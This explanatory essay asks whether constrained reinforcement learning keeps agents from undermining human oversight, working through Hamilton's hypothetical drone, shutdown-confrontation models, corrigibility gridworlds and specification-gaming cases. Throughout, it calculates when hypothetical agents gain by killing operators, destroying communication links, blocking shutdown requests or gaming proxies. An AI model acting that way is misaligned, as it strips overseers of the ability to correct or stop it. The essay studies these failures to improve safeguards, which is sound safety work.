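# Does constraint-based reinforcement learning stop agents from circumventing human oversight?

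## What are constrained reinforcement learning and oversight channels?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts and receives a numerical score, and training gradually shifts it towards actions that score well. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, separate from the score, which counts some harm the designer wants to limit. The field developed around physical safety problems, such as keeping robot arms from injuring the people working next to them. It is less clear whether the same technique keeps an agent from tampering with the people and equipment that supervise it.

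Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. He presented it as a simulated test, but no such simulation took place, and he later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* recounts the story. In it, a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator gave the final go or no-go. The operator sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then taught it that it would lose points for doing that. The drone next destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

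The Air Force denied having run any such test, simulated or real. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) gives no further details of the thought experiment or where outside the military it originated. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real system behaves.

It is still a precise statement of a problem, because anyone can check the incentives with a little arithmetic. Suppose a mission has ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator vetoes four of them. Obeying the operator earns 6 points. Killing the operator earns 10 points minus the penalty, so a penalty of 20 brings the total to −10. Destroying the tower earns 10, because nobody attached a penalty to towers. A learner that compares these totals ends up at the tower, and it would end up there if the penalty for killing the operator were 20,000. Destroying the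 tower is a substitute act: it carries no cost and achieves the same end as the act the trainers penalised. (Safety researchers call the general pattern the nearest unblocked strategy.)

Hamilton's story assumes, without saying so, that the drone may fire when it hears nothing from its operator. If it needed a "go" first, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave it without permission to fire, and it would gain no points. The War Zone raised a similar point, asking whether a drone that needed human approval could have rewritten its own parameters. It also asked why the drone only lost points for attacking its own side, when geofencing, a software boundary on where an aircraft may operate, might have prevented the attack.

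### States, actions, rewards and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives a standard account of reinforcement learning. An agent interacts in steps with its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state.

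One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". A policy can also involve chance, as in "when the battery is low, search one time in five and otherwise recharge".

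The return is the total reward over a run. Luck affects any single run, so trainers compare policies by their expected return, the average over all the runs a policy could produce. Most formulations also discount the future: they multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37. Writing π for the policy, r_t for the reward at step t and E for the average over chance, the expected return is

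J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … ]

A problem of this form is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future.

Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. By that rule, the drone's operator, the radio and the tower are all part of the environment, like the missile sites. This matters for oversight because they have no special status in the mathematics, so an action that affects them is a candidate like any other if it raises the expected return.

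### Penalties, budgets and hard rules

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, leaves the reward alone and adds one or more costs. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. A cost is a number that counts the behaviour the designer wants limited, such as 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. It has an expected discounted total, J_c(π), which one computes exactly as for reward. The designer also chooses a budget d, the highest expected total cost the constraint allows. The problem is then:

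maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The feasible set contains every policy that satisfies the constraint as written, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest expected return. If there are several costs, each has its own budget. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) argue that for many applications, specifying constraints alongside a reward is more convenient than shaping all behaviour through the reward. One of their examples is an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and might damage itself or the plant, or hurt someone nearby, while it experiments.

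Hamilton's drone had a simpler safeguard, a penalty, which is an amount subtracted from the reward when a listed act occurs, with no separate limit. A penalty fails to deter an act when the agent gains more from the act than the penalty subtracts. Suppose the imaginary drone has a mission with forty sites and the operator vetoes twenty-five. Obedience now earns 15 points, while killing the operator earns 40 − 20 = 20, so the penalty that deterred the act in the small mission no longer does.

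Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. A penalty coefficient sets how heavily violations count against task performance, but it does not directly set how much violation results. To reach a particular level, the designer has to guess a coefficient, train, check the result and guess again. In a case they replicate, where at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, this search took seven training runs. They also give a problem in which no coefficient works. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is x = arcsin(ε). If the designer instead minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x), any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin(x) lower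 than required and greatly worsens performance.

That example only partly applies here. Finite CMDPs that allow randomised policies have a simpler, linear structure, so a correct penalty per unit of cost generally exists. But it isn't known in advance, and constrained-learning algorithms use much of their computation to find it.

A budget sets the level of damage directly, but only on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left any number of times, earning one point and doing one unit of damage each time, before it goes right and stops. If the designer limits expected damage to c, the best policy is to go left with probability c/(1+c) at every step. With c = 5, the average damage is exactly 5, but about one run in six does no damage, about one in three does more than 5 units, and about one in seven does more than 10.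 If the limit of 5 must hold with probability one, the best policy is to go left five times and then right on every run. Both policies have the same average damage and reward.

Limits on average cost are a poor fit for oversight because losing an overseer is usually a single, often irreversible event. Suppose a designer gives the drone a cost of 1 for killing the operator and a budget of 0.01. Ignoring discounting, that permits an average of one operator death per hundred missions, regardless of how many missile sites there are. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that when the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, J_c is essentially the discounted probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, so a late loss of oversight counts much less against the budget than an early one.

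The designer can also limit the probability of failure directly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the chance of at least one violation in a run is never greater than the expected number of violations. Keeping the expected undiscounted number of violations to 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of any violation to at most 1%. But a policy that rarely violates the constraint, and does so many times when it does, can meet the probability limit and still exceed the limit on expected violations. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the two formulations are not equivalent. They extended a constrained-learning method to cover probability limits and ran the resulting policies on two physical robots, a humanoid and a small drone.

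A hard rule is stricter than either because the agent must never break it, at any step, on any run. Wachi and colleagues review seven common formulations of safety constraints, and the strictest are hard rules that require a limit to hold at every step with probability one. Kushwaha and colleagues give the maximum torque on a robot's joint as an example, since exceeding it even once can wreck the hardware. They say that learning alone handles such rules badly, and that in practice engineers often enforce them with an external component that checks or overrides each action. Geofencing would be one such component. The budget and the hard rule coincide when costs are never negative and d is 0, because the expected total can then be zero only if the cost is zero on essentially every run.

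The stricter formulations do not protect the imaginary communication tower. Even if we replace the drone's penalty with a budget of zero, or with an absolute prohibition on killing the operator, the policy that destroys the tower still has J_c = 0. That policy is therefore feasible, and at 10 points it is the best feasible policy.

### The parts of an oversight channel

An oversight channel is any person, device or link through which humans observe, veto, correct or stop an agent. Interference is an act by the agent that makes such a channel less effective. The channel in Hamilton's story has five parts, and the drone could interfere with any of them.

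| Part | What it contributes | Interference by the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Someone present and able to act | Kill the operator |
| Information | Camera images, sensor readings, the agent's own reports | Turn the camera so that the operator never sees the target |
| Decision | The judgement to allow, correct or stop | Send so many requests that the operator approves them unread |
| Link | Carries the decision to the agent | Destroy the communication tower |
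| Mechanism | Carries the decision out | Disable the weapons lock that a "no-go" engages |

Research on human overseers identifies similar components. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means that some action available to the overseer would avert the risk, and epistemic access means knowing that the risk is imminent and what would help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes self-control as being in charge of one's own actions, so not exhausted or drunk, and fitting intentions as the motivation to do the job properly. Causal power depends on the link and the mechanism, epistemic access depends on the information, and the other two conditions affect the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly treats the capacity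 to intervene as dependent on both understanding and control.

This breakdown is useful for checking a constraint, since a cost on one part does not cover the others. Physical attacks are easy to specify because a designer can count destroyed towers. How to count the requests that lead an operator to respond out of habit rather than review carefully is much less clear, and a drone that sends many requests may simply have found many targets.

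### Obedience, meaning and incentive

Discussions of constrained agents tend to conflate three questions: whether the agent obeys the constraint, keeping J_c within d; whether the constraint captures what the designer meant; and whether interfering with oversight would still earn the agent more reward if nothing prevented it.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. A clumsy drone that crashes into the operator's hut breaks the constraint and gains nothing by it. The drone that destroys the tower fully obeys its constraint, but the constraint doesn't cover what its designers cared about.

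That second failure has plenty of precedent. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses a series of anecdotes about such failures and says that experienced developers expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. It advises that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation". Its examples concern rewards, but a cost is also a formula that somebody wrote down or fitted to data, so costs probably have loopholes too.

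Incentive is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an agent can still have a reason to interfere with oversight when its constraint is well written and obeyed. In the ten-site mission, even if a cost covers all five parts of the channel, the operator's four vetoes still deny the drone four points. The drone would still gain points by interfering if the cost failed to register it, so its good behaviour depends entirely on the cost signal. If the mission instead allowed the drone to fire only after receiving a "go", destroying the tower would gain it nothing, even if no cost covered towers, although forging a "go" would now be worth four points. The sections below cover obedience, meaning and incentive in turn.

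## Why does forbidding one act lead an agent to a similar one?

Suppose Hamilton's imaginary drone has a single missile site in view, worth 10 points. As in the original story, the drone is allowed to fire if it hears nothing. The operator vetoes half of all strikes, so a drone that always obeys earns 5 points on average. The drone can also escape the veto in three ways, each of which earns 10 points minus the effort it takes. Harming the operator takes 1 point of effort, destroying the communication tower takes 2, and ignoring its own radio receiver takes 3, perhaps because the receiver also supplies navigation data.

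Now the trainers add a penalty of 100 to one act after another:

| Acts with a penalty of 100 | Obey | Harm the operator | Destroy the tower | Ignore the receiver | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | Harm the operator |
| Harming the operator | 5 | −91 | 8 | 7 | Destroy the tower |
| Harming the operator, destroying the tower | 5 | −91 | −92 | 7 | Ignore the receiver |
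| All three | 5 | −91 | −92 | −93 | Obey |

Each penalty stops the drone only from doing the act it targets. Obeying the operator's veto started as the worst of the drone's four options, and it becomes the best only once all three alternatives are penalised. Until then, the drone switches to another alternative that isn't penalised, and the veto is useless.

As in the ten-site mission, neither a larger penalty nor a hard ban would change this. A penalty of 2 for harming the operator has the same effect as a penalty of 100, because even 2 lowers that option from 9 points to 7, below the 8 for destroying the tower. Raising a penalty helps only if it is too small to make the act worse than obeying. Here, penalties above 4 for harming the operator, 3 for the tower and 2 for the receiver would be enough. The trainers' difficulty is knowing which acts to penalize.

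Hard bans have the advantage that no gain can outweigh them, which is why Barrington (2023) argues for them in *Absolutist AI*. The proposed agent would prefer that nobody press its shutdown button, but it would have absolute duties not to interfere and to comply if someone did. Barrington concedes that such a system would look for loopholes in its duties, so designers would have to word them precisely. A ban on killing, for instance, might lead an AI to make people so miserable that they killed themselves.

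A ban must also specify how much risk it forbids. A ban on only those acts that are certain to kill would still allow an act with a 90% chance of killing the operator, while a ban on any risk at all would prevent the drone from ever taking off. Barrington proposes rounding expected harm to the nearest multiple of some threshold, so that small risks count as zero. An agent could then split one deadly act into many, each with a risk small enough to round to zero. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent accumulates risk, which should help, but this requires tracking the accumulated risk correctly.

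### How much is it worth to escape a veto?

An agent can substitute another act for a forbidden one if the other act has the same effect on the oversight channel, carries no cost or penalty, and reduces the agent's reward less than the veto does. The substitution fails if any of these conditions is missing. For example, the first is missing when the drone needs a "go" before it can fire.

The number of points lost to the veto matters just as much. In the table, the veto takes away 5 points on average, which is more than the effort of any of the three acts. If the operator vetoed only 15% of strikes, obeying would earn 8.5 points and harming the operator would be the only act worth doing, so one penalty would be enough. At 25%, obeying would earn 7.5 points, and the trainers would need to penalise destroying the tower as well. A list of penalties that works with a lenient operator can therefore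 fail with a strict one, even though the drone and its options are the same. Tests with an operator who rarely objects will make such a drone look safer than it is.

Shutdown is a much more expensive veto because it removes all future reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, and at every step there is a 1% chance that humans switch it off permanently. Remaining under oversight is then worth

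1 + (0.99 × 0.99) + (0.99 × 0.99)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.3

Without the risk of shutdown, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A 1% chance of shutdown per step removes about half of that, because discounting by 0.99 is already equivalent to a 1% chance that everything ends at each step, and an additional 1% roughly doubles that chance.

Saklakov (2026) models this comparison in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. The agent can take an action called Confront, which always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown, but causes a one-off loss C. The agent earns no ordinary reward during that step, so confronting is worth 99 − C instead of 100 − C. With the numbers above, confronting is the better choice whenever C is below 48.75. The agent would therefore gain from disabling its off switch even if it lost as much reward as it earns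 in 48 steps of work.

The incentive for confrontation is strongest when an agent weighs the distant future heavily and faces a high risk of shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown per step, the threshold falls to about 3.7. With a discount factor of 0.5, confrontation leaves the agent worse off even when the risk is 50% and C is zero, because it loses more by missing one step of reward than it gains from a safer future. Keeping the discount factor at 0.99 but cutting the risk to 0.1% lowers the threshold to about 8.

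Two of Saklakov's assumptions may also make confrontation look better than it is. The first is that confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt led straight to shutdown, the agent would need a success rate above about 51% to gain from confrontation, even with C at zero. The second is that the agent's behavior doesn't affect the probability of shutdown. If humans shut down only agents that misbehave, an agent could protect most of its future reward by behaving well.

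Saklakov also proves that an aligned agent never confronts, representing alignment by a value of C that exceeds any possible gain (the bottom row of the drone table). This follows easily because the model uses a single action, Confront, for disabling the switch, evading oversight and using force, so a large enough penalty on it rules out all three. A real designer would have to identify each of those acts before penalizing it. The model is useful for estimating how much an agent stands to gain from escaping oversight, but not for checking whether a list of prohibitions is complete.

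### The button that blocks requests

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a small simulated world with the same structure as the drone table. To reach a target tile, an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. An agent rewarded only for reaching the target goes straight there and refuses any request. If the designer penalises or bans refusal, the best policy is to detour and press the button first, so that no request arrives. If the designer rewards acceptance instead, the agent has a reason to go back and trigger requests that would not otherwise occur.

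In this small environment, the designer could penalise both pressing the button and refusing. Hudson argues that this approach doesn't work when the ways to block a request are too many to list, or when the agent notices ways that humans missed.

Hudson also trained agents in a version with two kinds of interruption tile, only one of which was an authorised shutdown channel. The agent was supposed to disable the unauthorised tile and leave the authorised one working. Agents with a built-in rule to accept every authorised request almost never did both, and neither did agents that received a bonus for accepting. A ban on refusal would produce this result if it led agents to press the button instead. However, an agent that failed to disable the unauthorised tile would also have counted as a failure, so the result doesn't show whether agents were substituting one act for the other.

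Hudson's alternative is to change which form of resistance is easiest. The trainers would first give the drone a way to refuse vetoes that takes no effort and earns the full 10 points. It would then gain nothing by harming the operator for 9 points or destroying the tower for 8. Next, at the moment the drone chose an action, the trainers would reward it with the total it could expect if it refused all vetoes, plus a small bonus if it accepted them. Accepting would now be the best choice, and the drone would have no reason to prevent the veto from being sent. Agents trained this way usually behaved as intended in Hudson's experiment. The method requires every other way of blocking a request to take at least a little effort, because an agent that could block requests without effort would do equally well by blocking them or leaving them alone. It also depends on accurate predictions of what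 the agent would have earned.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

This pattern is usually called "nearest unblocked strategy", after an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about AI risk. The entry describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to produce human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When its programmers penalise that, it plans to give them cocaine instead. The programmers then penalise a whole list of drugs, and the AI plans research into a drug that isn't on the list. After they penalise giving people any psychoactive drug by force, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily.

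Yudkowsky also puts the story in symbols. In round i, the AI maximises a function U_i, and its best available option, X_i, is one that humans dislike. They add a penalty P_i that excludes it, producing a new function U_(i+1). For a time, the AI's new best option is acceptable. Then the AI becomes able to consider more options, and the best one under U_(i+1) is very similar to X_i, changed just enough to avoid P_i.

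The middle period, when the drone behaves acceptably, is the dangerous one for anyone running tests. Suppose its trainers have penalised harming the operator and destroying the tower, and the drone hasn't yet discovered that it can ignore its receiver. Obeying is the best option it knows, so it will pass every test they set. Its behaviour will change when it discovers that it can earn 7 points by ignoring the receiver, even though its rewards are the same as before.

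Arbital lists preconditions for the problem to recur. The AI must choose acts for their consequences, or run some similar search, so that whatever made the blocked option attractive also makes similar options attractive. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all those options. The designers must also be unable to state exactly what they value in it. Noughts and crosses isn't rich enough, because a designer can check every square and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose as the centre. Chess is far richer, but a program can identify a win exactly, so programmers don't need an endless series of patches to define good play.

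Oversight probably meets these conditions in most real settings, because some forms of interference, such as sending an operator too many requests, are hard to define. A simulated grid with one button doesn't meet them, so results from such grids can make it look easy to list every form of interference. Yudkowsky concludes that designers should confine an AI to strategies they have actively approved, instead of letting it choose any strategy they haven't forbidden. That would avoid most substitutes, but it would also rule out good strategies that nobody thought to approve.

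Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) made an earlier argument about oversight specifically in *Corrigibility*. They consider an agent with separate penalties for deceiving its programmers, manipulating them and blocking its shutdown button. They argue that if the agent would still achieve its own goals better when the programmers hold false beliefs, the deception penalty only gives it a reason to look for "exotic ways" of influencing those beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception. They object to this search even if the designers expect it to fail, because nobody should build a system to run a search that will harm them if it succeeds.

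How far this applies to constrained reinforcement learning depends on whether the search for alternatives happens during training or while the agent acts. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that reasons about its options as it acts. Many trained agents don't do this. Training searches over policies, and the finished policy maps states to actions without searching further. Such an agent can learn a substitute for the forbidden act only if it came across one during training. This limit no longer applies if training continues after deployment or the agent can plan.

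The researcher Paul Christiano raises a different objection in the comments on the Arbital entry. He agrees that "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" is a hopeless way to build an advanced AI, but thinks sensible designers will see this and won't try it. Yudkowsky replies that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich space of options whatever their designers intend. The disagreement hardly matters for constrained reinforcement learning, because a CMDP maximises a reward over the policies its constraint allows, which is the approach they both distrust.

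### Learning a general rule from particular bans

Designers can treat a set of bans as examples of a wider rule and have the agent learn that rule. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. The owner could add a ban for each colour, but it would be better if the robot inferred that it shouldn't break any vase. Even the ban on breaking white vases requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise them in different rooms and in different light.

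There are decent reasons to think that an agent trained not to do one thing could learn to avoid similar things too. A child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. Neural networks for vision often do well on images unlike any in their training data. And "don't break vases" is a simpler rule than "don't break white vases", so a learner that favours simple rules should find it first.

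But sometimes the simpler rule is the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the hypothesis that reward comes from the button may explain the evidence more simply than any account of what the people wanted. Similarly, suppose the drone learns from two examples, a penalty for harming the operator and another for destroying the tower. Both fit the rule "don't interfere with oversight", but they also fit "don't damage anything on your own side", which is at least as simple and would let the drone ignore its receiver. More examples would help, particularly of interference that damages nothing. Whether a learned prohibition covers the right acts therefore depends on the data and the learner, and the problem is harder when the cost itself comes from a learned model.

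### What happened when researchers patched real systems

Anecdotes from training runs fit the pattern loosely. *AI Finds A Way* recounts an experiment in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The hiders found they could pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, so the researchers enclosed the playground and penalised agents for leaving it. Later, the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new outer walls so that the seekers couldn't use the ramps to climb into the hiders' shelters. Both tricks kept the seekers away, but they were very different and several rounds of ordinary play separated them, so it is a stretch to call the second the nearest strategy to the first.

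The same collection describes agents in the computer game StarCraft II that earned points for damaging enemy units. They learned to let the enemy's shields recover so that they could damage them again. Agents in the same project also learned to leave the area where they had control, which handed their units to the game's competent built-in AI. *AI Finds A Way* presents this as following a fix for the shield trick. But the researcher who describes it says it happened in the first experiments, before the team added the extra rewards for damage, so it may not have been a response to the fix.

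Developers can also run out of exploits to patch, at least for a while. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model that repairs software, describes how agents in training looked up published fixes instead of working out their own. The developers used a separate agent to search the training environments for leaks and other weaknesses, and it found many exploits that their existing precautions didn't cover. They closed these and repeated the search until the agent could find no successful exploit in any of the environments. This is a sensible way to extend a list of forbidden acts, and it goes well beyond waiting for failures to occur. However, it shows only that this agent could find no more exploits in these environments, and Yudkowsky's story concerns a later, more capable agent.

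### A cleaning robot with two ways to cheat

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the bottom row of the drone table. It shows what happens when a designer penalizes every known way of cheating, though it doesn't involve oversight. A simulated robot works in a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt and another a disposal bin. It has 40 steps in which it can move, vacuum or cover. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt, or drops it if the robot is at the bin. The robot can carry only one unit at a time. Covering puts a rug over the dirt.

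The robot's reward comes from a proxy, a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The true reward, which the robot never receives during training, is 1 for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin. The robot can cheat by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it. Osei first tested two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and delivered none, and its final sensor reading averaged 24.0. The other, an honest policy, delivered an average of 3.6 units and its final reading averaged 23.9, so the sensor readings barely distinguished the two.

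Osei then trained an agent on the proxy, using a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action. For a second agent, training also subtracted twice a cost from the proxy reward. The cost was 1 each time the robot covered dirt, and 1 if it was still carrying dirt when time ran out. Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but it worked as a penalty because the multiplier stayed at 2 and there was no limit on total cost. Both agents also received small extra rewards for moving towards dirt or the bin, in a form that doesn't change which policy is best.

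| Final policy | Proxy only | Proxy with cost term |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Cover actions | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Reported total cost | 2 | 1 |

The incentives explain the change. Without the cost term, covering a unit of dirt and delivering it each earn 1 point, but covering takes a single action and delivering takes a long walk. With the cost term, covering earns 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than leaving the dirt alone.

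Osei also proves that on every run of this gridworld

proxy = true + cost

where "proxy" is the rise in the sensor reading over the run. A delivered unit adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. A unit that the robot covers, or carries until the end, adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. Dirt that the robot never touches adds nothing to any of them. The cost is therefore exactly the amount by which the sensor overstates the cleaning, even though the agent never observes the true reward. It follows that if a designer caps the total cost at K on every run, the true reward can never be lower than the proxy minus K. Osei didn't train an agent under such a cap. The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because a robot that stands still satisfies it without cleaning anything.

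Osei reports that the identity holds for both trained agents, since 2 = 0 + 2 and 3 = 2 + 1. The figures for the proxy-only agent are not quite consistent. The grid starts with 20 cells that look clean, so a final reading of 23 means the proxy rose by 3. Perhaps the robot covered two units and kept a third, in which case the cost would also be 3 and the identity would still hold.

The agent with the cost term didn't stop cheating completely either. It never covered anything, but it had a cost of 1, and the only other source of cost is dirt that the robot was still carrying at the end. Osei nevertheless describes its final policy as free of both exploits, and attributes the incomplete cleaning to the robot moving back and forth near the edges of the grid. Discounting may have contributed. Training used a discount factor of 0.95, which reduced the charge of 2 for undelivered dirt to less than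 1 point if the robot picked the dirt up at least 14 steps before the end. Picking dirt up and keeping it was therefore better than leaving it alone, although delivering it would have been better still, because the robot could then have collected more. The robot also couldn't tell when the charge would apply, because the network's input had no clock.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the cost term, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch consisted of demonstrations by an honest policy. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent, so the cost term alone was apparently not enough for it to learn to clean. Both agents also trained on one fixed layout, so we don't know whether the second would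 behave honestly on others.

The larger limitation for the question of substitution is that Osei knew about both exploits and penalized both from the start. Nobody trained an agent with a penalty on covering alone, which would correspond to the middle rows of the drone table. Even that would be a mild test in this gridworld, because the robot can carry only one unit of dirt. Picking dirt up and keeping it can replace at most one act of covering, and the robot has to visit the bin before it can pick up any more. The drone has no such limit, since ignoring its receiver once would free it from every later veto.

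## What does a constrained-learning guarantee promise?

Osei's multiplier was fixed, but full constrained-learning algorithms adjust it until the agent meets a budget, and some have proofs that limit how far a policy can exceed that budget. To see what such a proof would mean for oversight, suppose the designer of the drone with one missile site now anticipates every way it could disable the oversight channel. The cost is 1 for any mission in which the drone does so, whether by harming the operator, destroying the tower or ignoring its receiver, and 0 otherwise. The budget is 0.1.

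### Finding the best policy within a budget

If a problem has a modest number of states and the designer knows all the transition probabilities, linear programming gives an exact solution. This is a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum when the limits are weighted sums too, and Altman's 1999 work applies it to CMDPs. The unknowns are state-action frequencies. Write x(s, a) for the number of times the agent can expect to take action a in state s, discounted by γ^t as usual. The expected reward and cost are then sums over all pairs of states and actions:

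J_r = Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a) and J_c = Σ x(s, a)·c(s, a)

The frequencies must also fit the environment, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. If μ(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, then for every s′

Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ·Σ_(s,a) P(s′ | s, a)·x(s, a)

The programme finds the frequencies x(s, a) that maximise J_r while keeping J_c within d. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in that state.

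The drone makes one choice per mission, so its frequencies are simply probabilities that add up to 1. The problem is to maximise

5·x_obey + 9·x_harm + 8·x_tower + 7·x_ignore

while keeping x_harm + x_tower + x_ignore at or below 0.1. All three acts use up the budget at the same rate and harming the operator earns the most, so the whole budget goes on that. The best policy obeys in 90% of missions and harms the operator in the other 10%, which earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4 points on average.

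A drone that did the same thing on every mission could stay within this budget only by always obeying, which would earn it 5 points. More generally, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy with no randomness, while a CMDP may not.

Linear programming becomes impractical when states are too numerous to list, as they are for almost any robot. Most algorithms work instead with the Lagrangian, which combines reward and cost into one quantity using the multiplier λ (lambda):

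L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

The agent looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible, against an imaginary opponent who chooses any λ of zero or more to make L as small as possible. If a policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ, so the agent has to choose a feasible policy. Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, build their learning algorithm on this game. In practice, most algorithms alternate between two steps:

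1. Train the policy for a while on the combined reward r − λ·c.
2. Measure the average cost, then replace λ with λ + α·(J_c − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size α sets how fast λ moves.

Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 1, and the drone always switches to whichever act currently scores best. It begins by harming the operator on every mission, so J_c is 1 and λ rises by 0.9 per round. After five rounds λ is 4.5. Harming the operator now scores 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, which is less than obeying scores, so the drone obeys. J_c drops to 0 and λ falls by 0.1 per round until it is below 4, when the drone harms the operator again for one round. From then on, the drone harms the operator in one round out of every ten.

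With smaller steps, λ settles at 4, the extra reward the drone gets for harming the operator instead of obeying. A fixed penalty of 4 would make the two acts equally rewarding and give the drone no reason to prefer either one. In this simplified version, no single round produces the right policy, because the drone harms the operator on every mission in some rounds and on none in others. Only the average over rounds meets the budget. If training stopped after a round in which the drone always harms the operator, the finished drone would do the same.

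Neural-network policies change more gradually and can learn to randomise, but oscillation is a familiar problem with them too. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) lists several methods that dampen it by adding terms to the updates.

Even so, adjusting the multiplier automatically is much easier than guessing it. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden terrain 99% of the time and looking at a marker 90% of the time. Only two of the 49 combinations of fixed penalties they tried produced a policy that met both requirements and did the task well. When they added a third requirement, that the agent almost never run out of energy, none of 343 combinations worked.

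### Constrained policy optimisation

Multiplier methods are designed to produce a feasible policy by the end of training, but earlier policies may exceed the budget by any amount. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. At each update, the algorithm runs the current policy and uses the results to predict how changing it would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the budget. These predictions are accurate only near the current policy, so the algorithm also caps the size of the change at δ (delta). The policies within this cap form the "trust region".

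Achiam and colleagues prove that if each update solves this problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε (epsilon) is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action there would change expected future cost. The second term is the most by which the policy can exceed its budget.

That term can be very large. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it is about 140. An agent that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 100, so the bound rules out nothing in this case. Reducing the possible excess to 1 with the same ε would require a δ of about 0.0000005, which would make learning extremely slow, although ε would also shrink with smaller steps. The formula shows what makes violations worse, but the bound is too loose to use in a safety case.

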